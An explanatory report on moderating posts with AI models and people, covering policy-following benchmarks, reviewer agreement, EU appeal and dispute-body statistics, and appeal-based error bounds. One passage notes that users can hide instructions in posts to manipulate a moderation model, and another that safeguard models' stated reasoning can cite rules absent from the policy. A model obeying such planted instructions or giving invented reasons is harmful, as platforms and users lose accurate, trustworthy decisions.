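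Models that had only the definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. It is unclear how well this result would apply to a platform such as Meta, whose policy is 26,298 words long, compared with 3,014 for Bluesky's. Bluesky also does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had to approximate them with those of Hive, a company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels.

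Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the Bluesky policy raised its score only to 0.24.

One explanation is that such models have learned a general idea of what is unsafe and mostly ignore the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the image the same and changing the rules. For example, a photograph from a medical lesson that shows nudity may be allowed under a medical policy and forbidden under a family one. A model earned credit only if it answered correctly under both policies, so a model that always gives the same answer for the same image would score zero, while random guessing would score about 25%.

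Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 50.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5%. Six specialised safety models scored between 1.6% and 10.5%, well below what a coin flip would score. The researchers' own model, trained on matched pairs of policies, scored 72.1%. Companies have since released stronger general models, so the Gemini and GPT scores are probably out of date. The specialised models' low scores matter more to a platform considering buying one, because they suggest that editing the policy would often not change the model's decisions.

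For this test, the researchers had turned each policy into rules that software could apply to a list of facts about the image, so every question had one right answer and required no interpretation. People who took the test were right about 89% of the time, compared with 74% for Gemini. The models were making mistakes in applying rules, which is easier than interpreting a policy.

### Rules that depend on other rules

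The clauses of a statute usually depend on one another. One clause may forbid something, another may permit it in some circumstances, and a third may add a duty when some condition holds. Long platform policies have the same structure. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) says that LegalBench, a well-known set of legal reasoning tests, checks whether models understand individual rules but not how rules affect one another.

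Their own test uses 1,000 chatbot conversations with three policies for each. The simplest policy has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions. One exception waives an ordinary privacy rule when the user faces a deadline, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer has cleared the work. The hardest policy keeps this structure but expresses it in invented concepts, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned in training. The model has to list every rule the chatbot broke, typically five to seven, and no others.

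GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list of rules in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with invented concepts. This measure is strict, since one extra rule makes the whole answer wrong. Performance also fell steeply on a more lenient measure, with about 10%, 15% and 31% of the rules on either the model's list or the correct one missing from the other.

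These numbers warrant some caution because AI models wrote the conversations and policies, and other models voted on the correct answers. Human experts checked only samples, where they agreed with the models over 90% of the time.

When the rules were independent, a common mistake was to match keywords and overlook who was speaking. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view even though the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. This mistake would lead a model to remove the newspaper's report for praising the gunman. When a rule had an exception, models often relied on one phrase that resembled the exception's condition and missed other details showing that the exception didn't apply.

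Breaking up the policy greatly improves accuracy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got only 2.0% of the lists exactly right when it received a full policy with exceptions and conditions. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other clauses relevant to it, the same model reached 42.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out which clauses affect each other, which the researchers had already done for the model in the easier version.

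### Does the wording of the policy matter?

The wording of a policy can greatly affect small models' decisions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared several models' decisions before and after a paraphrase of the policy. On one test set, the paraphrase cut the share of harmless items that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged from 97% to 49%. Just swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut it to 33%. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the paraphrase only raised the share from 21% to 24%.

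The models in the Bluesky study were steadier, with 95% to 96% of their decisions staying the same as the researchers varied the amount of policy detail. But most posts are easy to judge, so this figure is weak evidence of consistency on hard ones. The researchers also used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

AI systems usually apply a written policy better when it is more complete. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), software used web research to draft more complete policies, and two unchanged models then classified posts under them. Average F1 rose from 0.752 to 0.792 for one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for the other. Most of the gain came in subjective categories such as violence and harassment, where a short definition leaves many cases unclear.

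But more text does not always supply the information needed to decide a case. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use about themselves. Agreement between models and people was low. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some judgments and worsened others, and the models often just restated the definition. This is not surprising, since a definition cannot establish who is speaking or to whom.

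### How often do human reviewers agree?

All these scores use human labels as the right answers, so they depend on how consistent the labels are. Researchers usually measure consistency with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance.

Suppose two reviewers each look at the same 1,000 posts. Each removes 100 of them, and they reach the same decision on 900.

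| | Reviewer B removes | Reviewer B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A removes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Reviewer A keeps | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If both had ignored the posts and removed 10% at random, they would both have removed about 10 and both have kept about 810, so they would have agreed 82% of the time. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

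$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Although the two reviewers agreed on 90% of posts, reviewer B would have kept half of the posts that reviewer A removed. The outcome for that half depended on which reviewer handled them.

Kappa also depends on how common removals are. If each reviewer had removed half the posts and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.88 for the table above. Majumdar and colleagues report agreement between people as kappa and agreement between models as AC1, so a reader cannot compare the two directly.

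Their human labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.813. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed posts on which two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had disagreed, and judged which model had made the better decision. Kappa fell to 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the two researchers agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. In those cases, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions.

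Some of the decisions that a benchmark counts as model errors are therefore readings of the policy that a reasonable person could share. But this does not excuse every error. In disagreements over whether a post was sexual or pornographic, the researchers preferred Gemma 4's decision 89% of the time. Nobody would defend the removal of the breast cancer image as a different reading of Meta's rule.

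### The Colombian police cartoon

Software can end disagreement between reviewers by applying one judgment to everybody, but this helps only if the judgment is right. In the Colombian cartoon case from the first section, one reviewer's mistake led Meta's software to remove the same image repeatedly.

Meta reversed itself in about 210 of the 215 appeals, but each reversal restored only one person's post and left the cartoon's entry in the matching bank. The Board reasonably thought that such a high success rate should have triggered a review of the entry. If Meta had suspended any entry after, say, ten successful appeals, the removals would have stopped early. The Board also considered such mistakes especially serious when the content is political protest against the state, as the cartoon was.

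Meta has also made the opposite mistake of leaving an image out of a bank. It banked a fake nude image resembling an American public figure but did not bank one resembling an Indian public figure until the Board asked about it. Meta explained that it had relied on press reports in the American case, and there had been none in the Indian one. In effect, it used press coverage as its test for lack of consent, which would miss almost every victim who is not famous.

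Voting among precedents reduces the risk from a single bad label but does not remove it. In the system Lu and colleagues describe, only sufficiently similar cases count toward the vote, so if only one stored case qualifies, its label determines the outcome. A written prompt has a similar weakness, because one careless sentence can affect every post on the platform.

### Can a prompt replace deliberation?

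Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that an AI system cannot interpret a written policy, partly for technical reasons. The model's developer may have added instructions that take priority over a moderation policy in the prompt, and users can hide instructions in their posts to manipulate the result. The test scores above support the general worry that a written policy does not reliably control a model, although better models may weaken the technical part of the argument.

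Their other reasons do not depend on accuracy. Moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and change the rules as a community's language changes. On volunteer-run forums, moderators learn where the rules work badly by applying them. If a model takes over, they stop learning this and may begin to reword their rules to suit the model. Someone still has to decide whether song lyrics deserve an exception, and a person who has never handled a lyric case will probably decide badly.

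Neumann and colleagues also argue that a model cannot take responsibility for its decisions and should therefore only assist people. This argument is less convincing against automating easy cases. A company can answer for its software's decisions as it does for a junior reviewer's. Users need a way to appeal to someone with the authority to change the decision, and a platform could provide that without involving a person in every first decision.

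The rival proposal would have models handle the easy cases and help experts with the hard ones. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that people should concentrate on complex edge cases, which would also reduce their exposure to disturbing material. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long comment threads and video transcripts for reviewers and draft explanations based on the policy. For the lyric, a model could flag that the teenager had tagged the dead boy's family, quote the rule and its exceptions, and leave the decision to the reviewer. Both camps accept this kind of help but disagree about whether a person also needs to decide if the lyric is a threat.

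The proposal works only if the platform can tell which cases are hard. One sign of a hard case is that the post resembles no precedent, and another is that two models disagree about it. Neither sign would catch a quotation that every model mistakes for praise.

The experts would also need to be suspicious of the model's reasons. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its safeguard models can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy they were given. A reviewer who reads only the draft explanation could enforce a rule that is not in the platform's policy.

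## How do appeals work, and how often do they succeed?

Users whose posts are removed have a strong reason to point out mistakes that a reviewer may miss by trusting a model's invented reasoning. In the European Union, they can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body, or go to court. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed their original decision, at least in part, in about 39% of the complaints they ruled on. Independent bodies side with users more often than that when they can see the post, but in most cases the platform does not send it.

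### From the notice to a court

| Stage | Who decides | What they see | Standard | Time | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision and notice | The platform, often by software | The post and the platform's own data | Mostly the platform's rules | Reasons due when the restriction starts | It takes effect at once |
| Internal complaint | The platform again, with staff supervising | The post, plus the user's explanation if the form has room for one | The same rules, or the law | No fixed number of days | Yes, the platform changes its own decision |
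| Out-of-court dispute body | An independent certified body | What the user sends and what the platform agrees to supply | The platform's rules, and at some bodies the law | Normally 90 days, at most 180 | No |
| Oversight Board (Meta only) | A panel of Board members | Meta's file, the user's statement, outside experts | Meta's rules and values, and human rights | Usually about 90 days after it takes a case | Yes for the post, no for wider recommendations |
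| Court | A judge | Evidence from both sides | Contract law and other law | Often months or years | Yes |

In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms and conditions rather than the law on illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The notice must also tell the user about the remedies, including the dispute bodies. Many users still don't hear about them, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre is a dispute body in Dublin, so it has an interest in more referrals, but it gives a specific example. A network of dispute bodies asked TikTok in July 2025 to make its references to them clearer. TikTok replied that it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not answer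 a follow-up in December.

There are now nine dispute bodies, and a user can go to one without first complaining to the platform. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform covers the cost of the procedure. The bodies apply different standards. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform followed its own policies, including any human rights standards in them. User Rights, a body in Berlin, also considers whether a post is illegal.

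The Oversight Board takes cases from anywhere in the world, but only about Meta's services and normally only after Meta has rejected the user's appeal. It chooses its cases and publishes decisions in a few dozen of the hundreds of thousands of appeals users send it each year. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or systems. Meta may refuse these but must respond publicly. It had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). At that point, the Board had only just agreed to its first review of Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

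The Board is therefore very unlikely to help any given user who appeals. Its influence comes from its recommendations. After the breast cancer case, for example, Meta improved its detection for everyone who posts that kind of image.

A user can go to court at any stage. Mekić sued X for hiding his account and won, but few people would sue over one comment. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, points out that a well-reasoned decision from a dispute body may help a user judge whether a lawsuit is worth it. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software.

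### Internal complaints in the second half of 2025

The largest platforms regulated under the DSA report their complaint figures on a common template. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports for July to December 2025 and finds 45.3 million decided complaints. Platforms fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of these cases, or 39.1%.

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed, at least in part |
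|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram together | 15.3 million | about 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million received | not disclosed |

TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube decided 83% of these complaints, mainly because they are so large. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the same six months, and software acted on 93.8% of the violating content without a person reviewing it first. If users contest even a small fraction of those removals, the platform receives millions of complaints. Services also define a complaint differently, so some of the gap between their totals may come from how they count.

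Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals in the first half of 2025 from people who disagreed with how Tumblr, a blogging service, handled their reports. Tumblr approved none of them and classed 159 as invalid.

The 39.1% average depends heavily on which services it includes. Without TikTok it falls to 35.5%, which Maynard takes as a sign that no single platform is responsible for the result. But without YouTube it rises to about 44.5%. A user deciding whether to complain would learn much more from the platform's own rate than from the average.

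YouTube's low rate may partly reflect repeated unfounded complaints. The DSA lets a platform temporarily stop processing complaints from someone who often files manifestly unfounded ones. The large platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the half-year, 1.52 million of them on YouTube. Some of these users were presumably abusing the system, but others may have later had a sound complaint and no way to submit it.

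All the figures are self-reported. The services for which Maynard lists outcomes account for about 41.2 million complaints, so his table leaves roughly 4 million of the total unexplained. The split between Meta's services may also be imperfect. In its earlier *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Meta said it could not always provide data for Facebook alone, and its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) contains the same warning.

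The European Commission reports a lower success rate over a longer period. Users had appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA began to apply, and platforms had reversed 30% of them. That volume roughly fits Maynard's six-month figure. The rate may be lower because complaints have become more successful, or because the two totals cover different things.

### What the dispute bodies can review

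Very few users who lose a complaint take it to a dispute body. In the second half of 2025, these bodies received 14,989 cases involving the large platforms, or about one for every 1,800 complaints that users had lost. They decided 7,770, and 85.5% of those decisions went against the platform.

Dispute bodies often rule for the user because the platform sent them nothing to review. The 85.5% figure combines these default decisions with decisions on the merits, so it does not show how often platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe reports the two separately.

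When someone submits a dispute, the Centre first checks that it handles disputes about that platform and policy. It does not handle hacked accounts or copyright, for example. It then asks the platform for the post. If the platform does not answer within 30 days and the post is still online, the Centre can view it through the user's link. If the platform has removed the post, only the platform can supply it, and after 30 days without an answer the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

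Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. There were nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) counted just over 3,300 disputes within the Centre's scope in its first ten months of operation, which overlap with the later period.

The Centre made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, taking 65 days on average. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) of those. The other 7,378 were default decisions.

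| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Reversed after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

(The default figure for accounts is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

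Adding the defaults to the reversals would give users a success rate of 88%, but that number mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, a figure with the same problem. In disputes about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the post, it decided 66% on missing information, nearly all in the user's favor. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it found the platform's decision unjustified in 72.1% of cases.

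The Centre's 59% also has limits. About half of the decisions behind it concern posts that the platform left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the Centre reversed 70% of those. More than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes came from three campaigning organisations, which presumably picked posts they thought they could win on. The Centre still sides with platforms more often than not in some categories, upholding them in 69% of disputes over misinformation left online and 63% of those over harassment.

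A dispute body also has some reason to favour users, since users choose where to take their disputes and platforms pay. These figures don't establish whether the Centre favours users, but an outside check of a sample of its decisions would help determine that.

### The missing account evidence

People care a great deal about losing an account, which may hold years of photographs or provide their income. Disputes about suspensions became the Centre's largest category soon after it began accepting them in June 2025. But it reviewed the evidence in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases.

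The Centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. In one Dutch case, the post TikTok sent praised someone for throwing a brick into a person's apartment, and the Centre agreed that the account had broken the rules on violence. In a Romanian case, the Centre found that the post behind a hate speech ban had not degraded anyone from a protected group. It recommended restoring the post and removing the strike, and TikTok did so.

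Meta received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts but supplied the content in fewer than 100. The Centre says platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the post, or send only the short biography from the user's profile. Some platforms have argued that the dispute procedure does not cover repeatedly sharing possibly violating content, which the Centre says is wrong. YouTube similarly claims that the DSA does not cover comments.

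Some of these difficulties are probably real. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision and assemble an account's history. The Austrian dispute body RTR said that the complicated process of setting platforms up to cooperate had hindered about 44% of its admissible cases. But if a platform cannot find the post behind a suspension, its own staff would also struggle to review the suspension properly, which is a more serious problem than a slow dispute procedure.

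Users therefore can't infer much from the 35% reversal rate for accounts. If platforms are more willing to send evidence when it is damning, they would lose a larger share of the other 5,000 cases. But those cases could also be mostly obvious spam, in which case platforms would lose a smaller share. Hughes (2026), who runs the Centre and was the Oversight Board's founding director, calls for an urgent solution in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission are now discussing common standards.

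### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

Platforms must engage with a dispute body's procedure in good faith, but they can reject the result, so a user can win and still get nothing.

In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of a nude portrait in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. Another case concerned a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about Russian missile strikes. The Centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

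The Centre cannot say which outcome is typical, because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaigning organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Platforms refused to carry out the rest or did not respond.

User Rights has better records. It measures how often the content ended up as the dispute body thought it should, including cases in which the body agreed with the platform. This happened close to 90% of the time for TikTok and about 13% of the time for Meta. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time with TikTok and less than 7% of the time with Meta's platforms. Although both companies are under the same law, the outcome of a dispute depends a great deal on which of them made the original decision.

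Starting a dispute can help a user even without a ruling. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms granted the user's request at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. One platform settled more than half of its cases this way, while another settled about 2%.

Hughes argues that decisions still matter when platforms ignore them, because regulators can use them together to see where moderation keeps failing. The DSA lists following such decisions as one way the largest platforms can reduce systemic risks. Hughes's point about regulation is reasonable, but a decision the platform ignores does little for the person whose account stays closed.

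### Meta's complaint form

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, the Commission objected that users did not appear to be able to add an explanation or evidence to an appeal. If software mistakes a teenager's rap lyric for a threat, for example, the teenager could often clear up the error in one sentence if the form had room for an explanation.

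A second review is weaker than it looks when the person or software deciding the appeal sees only the same post and the same rule. They then have little reason to reach a different answer unless the first decision was careless.

Commission officials had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. One official said people found it very difficult to appeal when Meta blocked a Facebook page. The case also concerned the tools for reporting illegal content and, in part, free speech. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act* quotes a senior EU official on "moderation that has gone too far".

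Meta denied breaking the law. The company said it had changed its reporting and appeal tools since the DSA came into force and was confident that they complied, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of commitments from Meta in the case legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Complaint forms on Facebook and Instagram will get a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Users will also be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

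Meta thereby avoided a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or more than €12 billion according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. News reports differ on whether the proceedings on these points have already ended. The Brussels Times mentions two closing decisions, while TechCentral.ie says the Commission will close the case once Meta has made the changes. Neither reports a final ruling that Meta broke the law.

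The text box should help people whose cases depend on a fact that isn't in the post, provided that whoever decides the complaint reads what they write.

### HateAid's test of the whole route

Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, tested how well the route works for people who report a post to get it removed. HateAid's *Rights without reach* covers 301 posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X that qualified lawyers considered very likely illegal, for example as insults, defamation or incitement to hatred.

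Platforms removed 44% of the posts after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. HateAid made 134 internal complaints about refusals to remove posts. Of these, 24% succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. These rates are far below Maynard's 39%, but they cover only complaints about content left online. His total also includes people trying to get their own posts and accounts back. HateAid does not claim that its sample is representative. For Facebook in 2025, it gives a success rate of 6% in one place and says in another that every complaint failed.

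YouTube had no complaint procedure for reported comments, and X had none for people who had reported a post under X's own rules. TikTok confirmed reports without a reference number, so someone who had filed several could not tell which report each answer was about.

HateAid then took 50 cases to four dispute bodies, which had decided 25 of them by the end of the test. They found the post illegal in 20 cases, and platforms removed about 13 of those posts. Another four posts disappeared while their cases were pending. The Maltese body ADROIT decided none of its 11 cases, and RTR decided one of 14. In all, seven proceedings had run past 180 days. Dispute bodies, as well as platforms, are therefore sometimes responsible for delays. After every available step, 57% of the 301 posts were gone.

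HateAid also suspected that software was deciding complaints alone, which it considers illegal. In 2024, TikTok answered 76% of HateAid's complaints after exactly 30 minutes, and X answered 88% in under an hour. In its transparency report, X says people oversee the review of all reports and complaints. TikTok says software first checks reports of illegal content against TikTok's rules. If the software finds no violation, a moderator considers whether the content is illegal.

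A fast answer is weak evidence that software decided a complaint, since a person can recognise a plain insult in seconds. TikTok's answers came at regular half-hour intervals, which is more suspicious, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers decided the complaints and software sent the answers in batches.

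## What do successful appeals reveal about the error rate?

Outsiders know little about how often platforms make mistakes, but the number of successful appeals gives a minimum for the number of mistakes, although the true number may be many times larger. The reversal rate, the share of decided appeals in which a platform changes its decision, is less useful. It differs from the error rate, which is the share of all the platform's decisions that are wrong under its own policy. A platform with a high reversal rate can easily be more accurate than one with a low rate.

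### Same reversals, different error rates

Suppose two moderation systems each remove 1 million posts.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Successful appeals | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Reversal rate | 45% | 10% |
| Error rate | 1% | 5% |

System A's reversal rate is much higher than System B's, yet A makes a fifth as many mistakes. The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals. Perhaps A's users appeal only when they have a good case, while spammers contest everything B removes. B's reviewers may also reject many valid appeals. If every reversal is justified, A corrects 45% of its mistakes and B only 9%.

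For the same reason, the 39% reversal rate across the largest platforms does not mean that 39% of their decisions were wrong.

For the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) similarly reported how many Facebook posts it removed in the EU under each policy and how many it restored after a complaint.

| Policy | Removed | Complaints | Restored after complaint | Share of complaints | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
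| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| All policies | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 34.9% | 3.3% |

Meta restored about the same share of the Facebook posts it removed under its cybersecurity and hateful conduct policies. But the number of complaints equaled 21% of removals for hateful conduct and less than 3% for cybersecurity. The success rate of complaints alone therefore makes the cybersecurity removals look very unreliable and the hateful conduct removals look fairly sound.

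### Successful appeals as a minimum

*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by Aayush Agarwal, Daron Veer Singh Sohi and Linda Cornelison of Meta, works out what successful appeals can prove. The paper is purely theoretical, with no evaluation and no results for any platform.

If granting an appeal means admitting a mistake, a platform that grants 4,500 appeals has made at least 4,500 mistakes. The number of successful appeals, *R*, therefore cannot exceed the number of wrongful removals, *F*. A removal counts as wrongful only if it breaks the platform's own policy, so removals that correctly apply a bad rule are not counted as errors.

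The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Every reversal in the count belongs to the group of removals under examination. If a platform removes a post in June and restores it in August, the reversal counts against June's removals.
- The platform counts each removal at most once, even if the user appeals twice.
- The second reviewer sees the same evidence as the first and applies the same version of the policy just as strictly.
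- The second reviewer is right to restore the post.

The third assumption excludes many appeals that users deserve to win. For example, the teenager should win if he explains that his post quotes a rap song, even though the first decision may have been reasonable without that explanation. Such appeals will probably become more common on Facebook and Instagram once Meta adds a text box to its complaint forms.

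Platforms also restore posts out of goodwill, after a policy change or by mistake. Agarwal and colleagues write ε for the share of reversals that are not true admissions of error, which gives:

$$F \geq (1-\varepsilon)R$$

If a tenth of the 4,500 reversals are not true admissions, the platform still made at least 4,050 mistakes.

People who appeal are not representative of everyone whose posts a platform removes, which would be a serious problem for an estimate of the error rate. The minimum is still valid, although it becomes less informative if fewer users with good cases appeal, because *R* falls.

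### Testing a declared target

A platform could use this minimum to test a promise about its accuracy. Suppose it declares an error budget, the largest share of its removals that it will allow to be wrong. The budget has to apply to a specific group of removals, and the platform has to set it before seeing how they turn out. With *D* for the number of removals and *b* for the budget, the platform has missed its target if:

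$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)R}{D} > b$$

In the paper's example, a platform removes 1 million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals and has a budget of 3%. The budget allows 30,000 mistakes, and the platform has apparently admitted to 47,000, or 4.7%. To keep within the budget, at least 17,000 of the reversals would have to be spurious:

$$1-\frac{30{,}000}{47{,}000} \approx 36.2\%$$

The platform could estimate what share of successful appeals revealed no error by asking reviewers to decide a sample of them again, without telling them how the appeals were decided. It may not need to, because to defend its record it would have to claim that this share is more than a third.

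The check can also give an early warning, because a partial count of reversals is still a valid minimum. If we ignore spurious reversals, this platform would exceed its budget after about 64% of its 47,000 reversals had arrived, and a platform heading for 150,000 would exceed it after 20%.

Early warnings matter because some failures are brief. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a short time in late 2025. A daily count of reversals might reveal such a problem long before a quarterly audit does. Someone still has to act on the warning, and Meta failed to act when nearly every appeal over the Colombian police cartoon succeeded.

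### Why a clean result proves little

If both hypothetical systems had a 3% limit on wrongful removals, System B would exceed it, since 5% of its removals are wrong. But its 4,500 reversals are only 0.45% of its removals, so comparing the reversal rate with the limit would not reveal the problem. The comparison would give the same result for System A, which is well within the limit.

Sometimes the check cannot detect a high error rate. If users can appeal only 20,000 of the million removals, reversals can never exceed 2% of removals, no matter how bad the moderation is. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the platform report such a result as uninformative, using a rule it sets before looking at the data.

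A platform can also avoid an alarm by granting fewer appeals, which corrects no mistakes and leaves more users without their posts.

Successful appeals also don't reveal mistakes that the classifier and the reviewers share. Suppose a platform's training material wrongly lists a harmless word as a slur. The classifier removes posts that contain it, and the reviewers, who learned from the same material, reject the appeals. Internal audits can miss the same mistakes, and out-of-court dispute bodies review very few cases.

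No platform has to declare a target. Platforms use the DSA's reporting template to report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals, along with the method behind the figures. But these figures describe past performance, and without a declared target there is no commitment to compare them against.

The rules also allow a platform to calculate its accuracy from complaint outcomes, which would make the check circular. Meta's main accuracy indicator, the "automation overturn rate", comes close to this. It is the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed, so Meta would appear more accurate if it rejected more appeals. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. Meta acknowledges that some restored posts were not errors and that some errors were never restored.

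Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to publish a target in advance, but recognise that a platform could choose a very lenient one. Their partial answer is to require the published target to be the one the platform uses internally. A regulator would need access to internal documents to enforce this.

### Estimating the mistakes nobody appealed

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* contrasts its approach with that of Schwemer (2024), who also notes that complaints understate error but proposes estimating the share of wrongful decisions that nobody appeals. This would give an actual error rate instead of a minimum, but the result would depend heavily on the estimated share, which cannot be inferred from the number of reversals. For example, 4,500 reversals imply 10,000 mistakes if 45% of mistakes end in a reversal, but 50,000 if only 9% do.

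A random audit can distinguish the two invented systems, which look the same in the appeal-based check, because it includes removals that nobody contested. Suppose auditors examine 2,000 random removals from each system and judge them all correctly. They would expect to find about 20 mistakes in System A's sample and 100 in System B's, giving 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.6% to 1.5% for A and 4% to 6% for B. These intervals don't overlap, so 2,000 reviews per system would be enough to tell them apart.

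Meta runs audits of this kind. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label samples of the content Meta has acted on. Two people may review the same item, with a third settling any disagreement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the averages were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

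In the 2025 report, Meta said that about one in ten removals was a mistake and that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second rate is much lower because it is the same mistakes as a share of all posts, including the vast number that Meta did not remove.

These audits suggest that appeals miss most of Meta's mistakes. If a tenth of the 23.8 million Facebook removals in the EU were wrong, Meta made about 2.4 million mistakes, three times the number of posts it restored after complaints. The comparison is rough because the audit was global and covered a later period. Still, a platform with these figures and an error budget of 5% would pass the appeal-based check but fail the audit by a wide margin.

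### What audits can get wrong

An audit's accuracy depends on how reliably its samples are labelled. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity on Instagram, meaning the share of content views that were of violating content, rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how staff labelled the samples. A similar change in labelling could alter measured precision even if moderation stayed the same.

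Internal quality review can also fail to prevent the errors that an outside court finds. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. According to a 2019 study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, this review did not appreciably change how often cases came back from appeal for a new decision.

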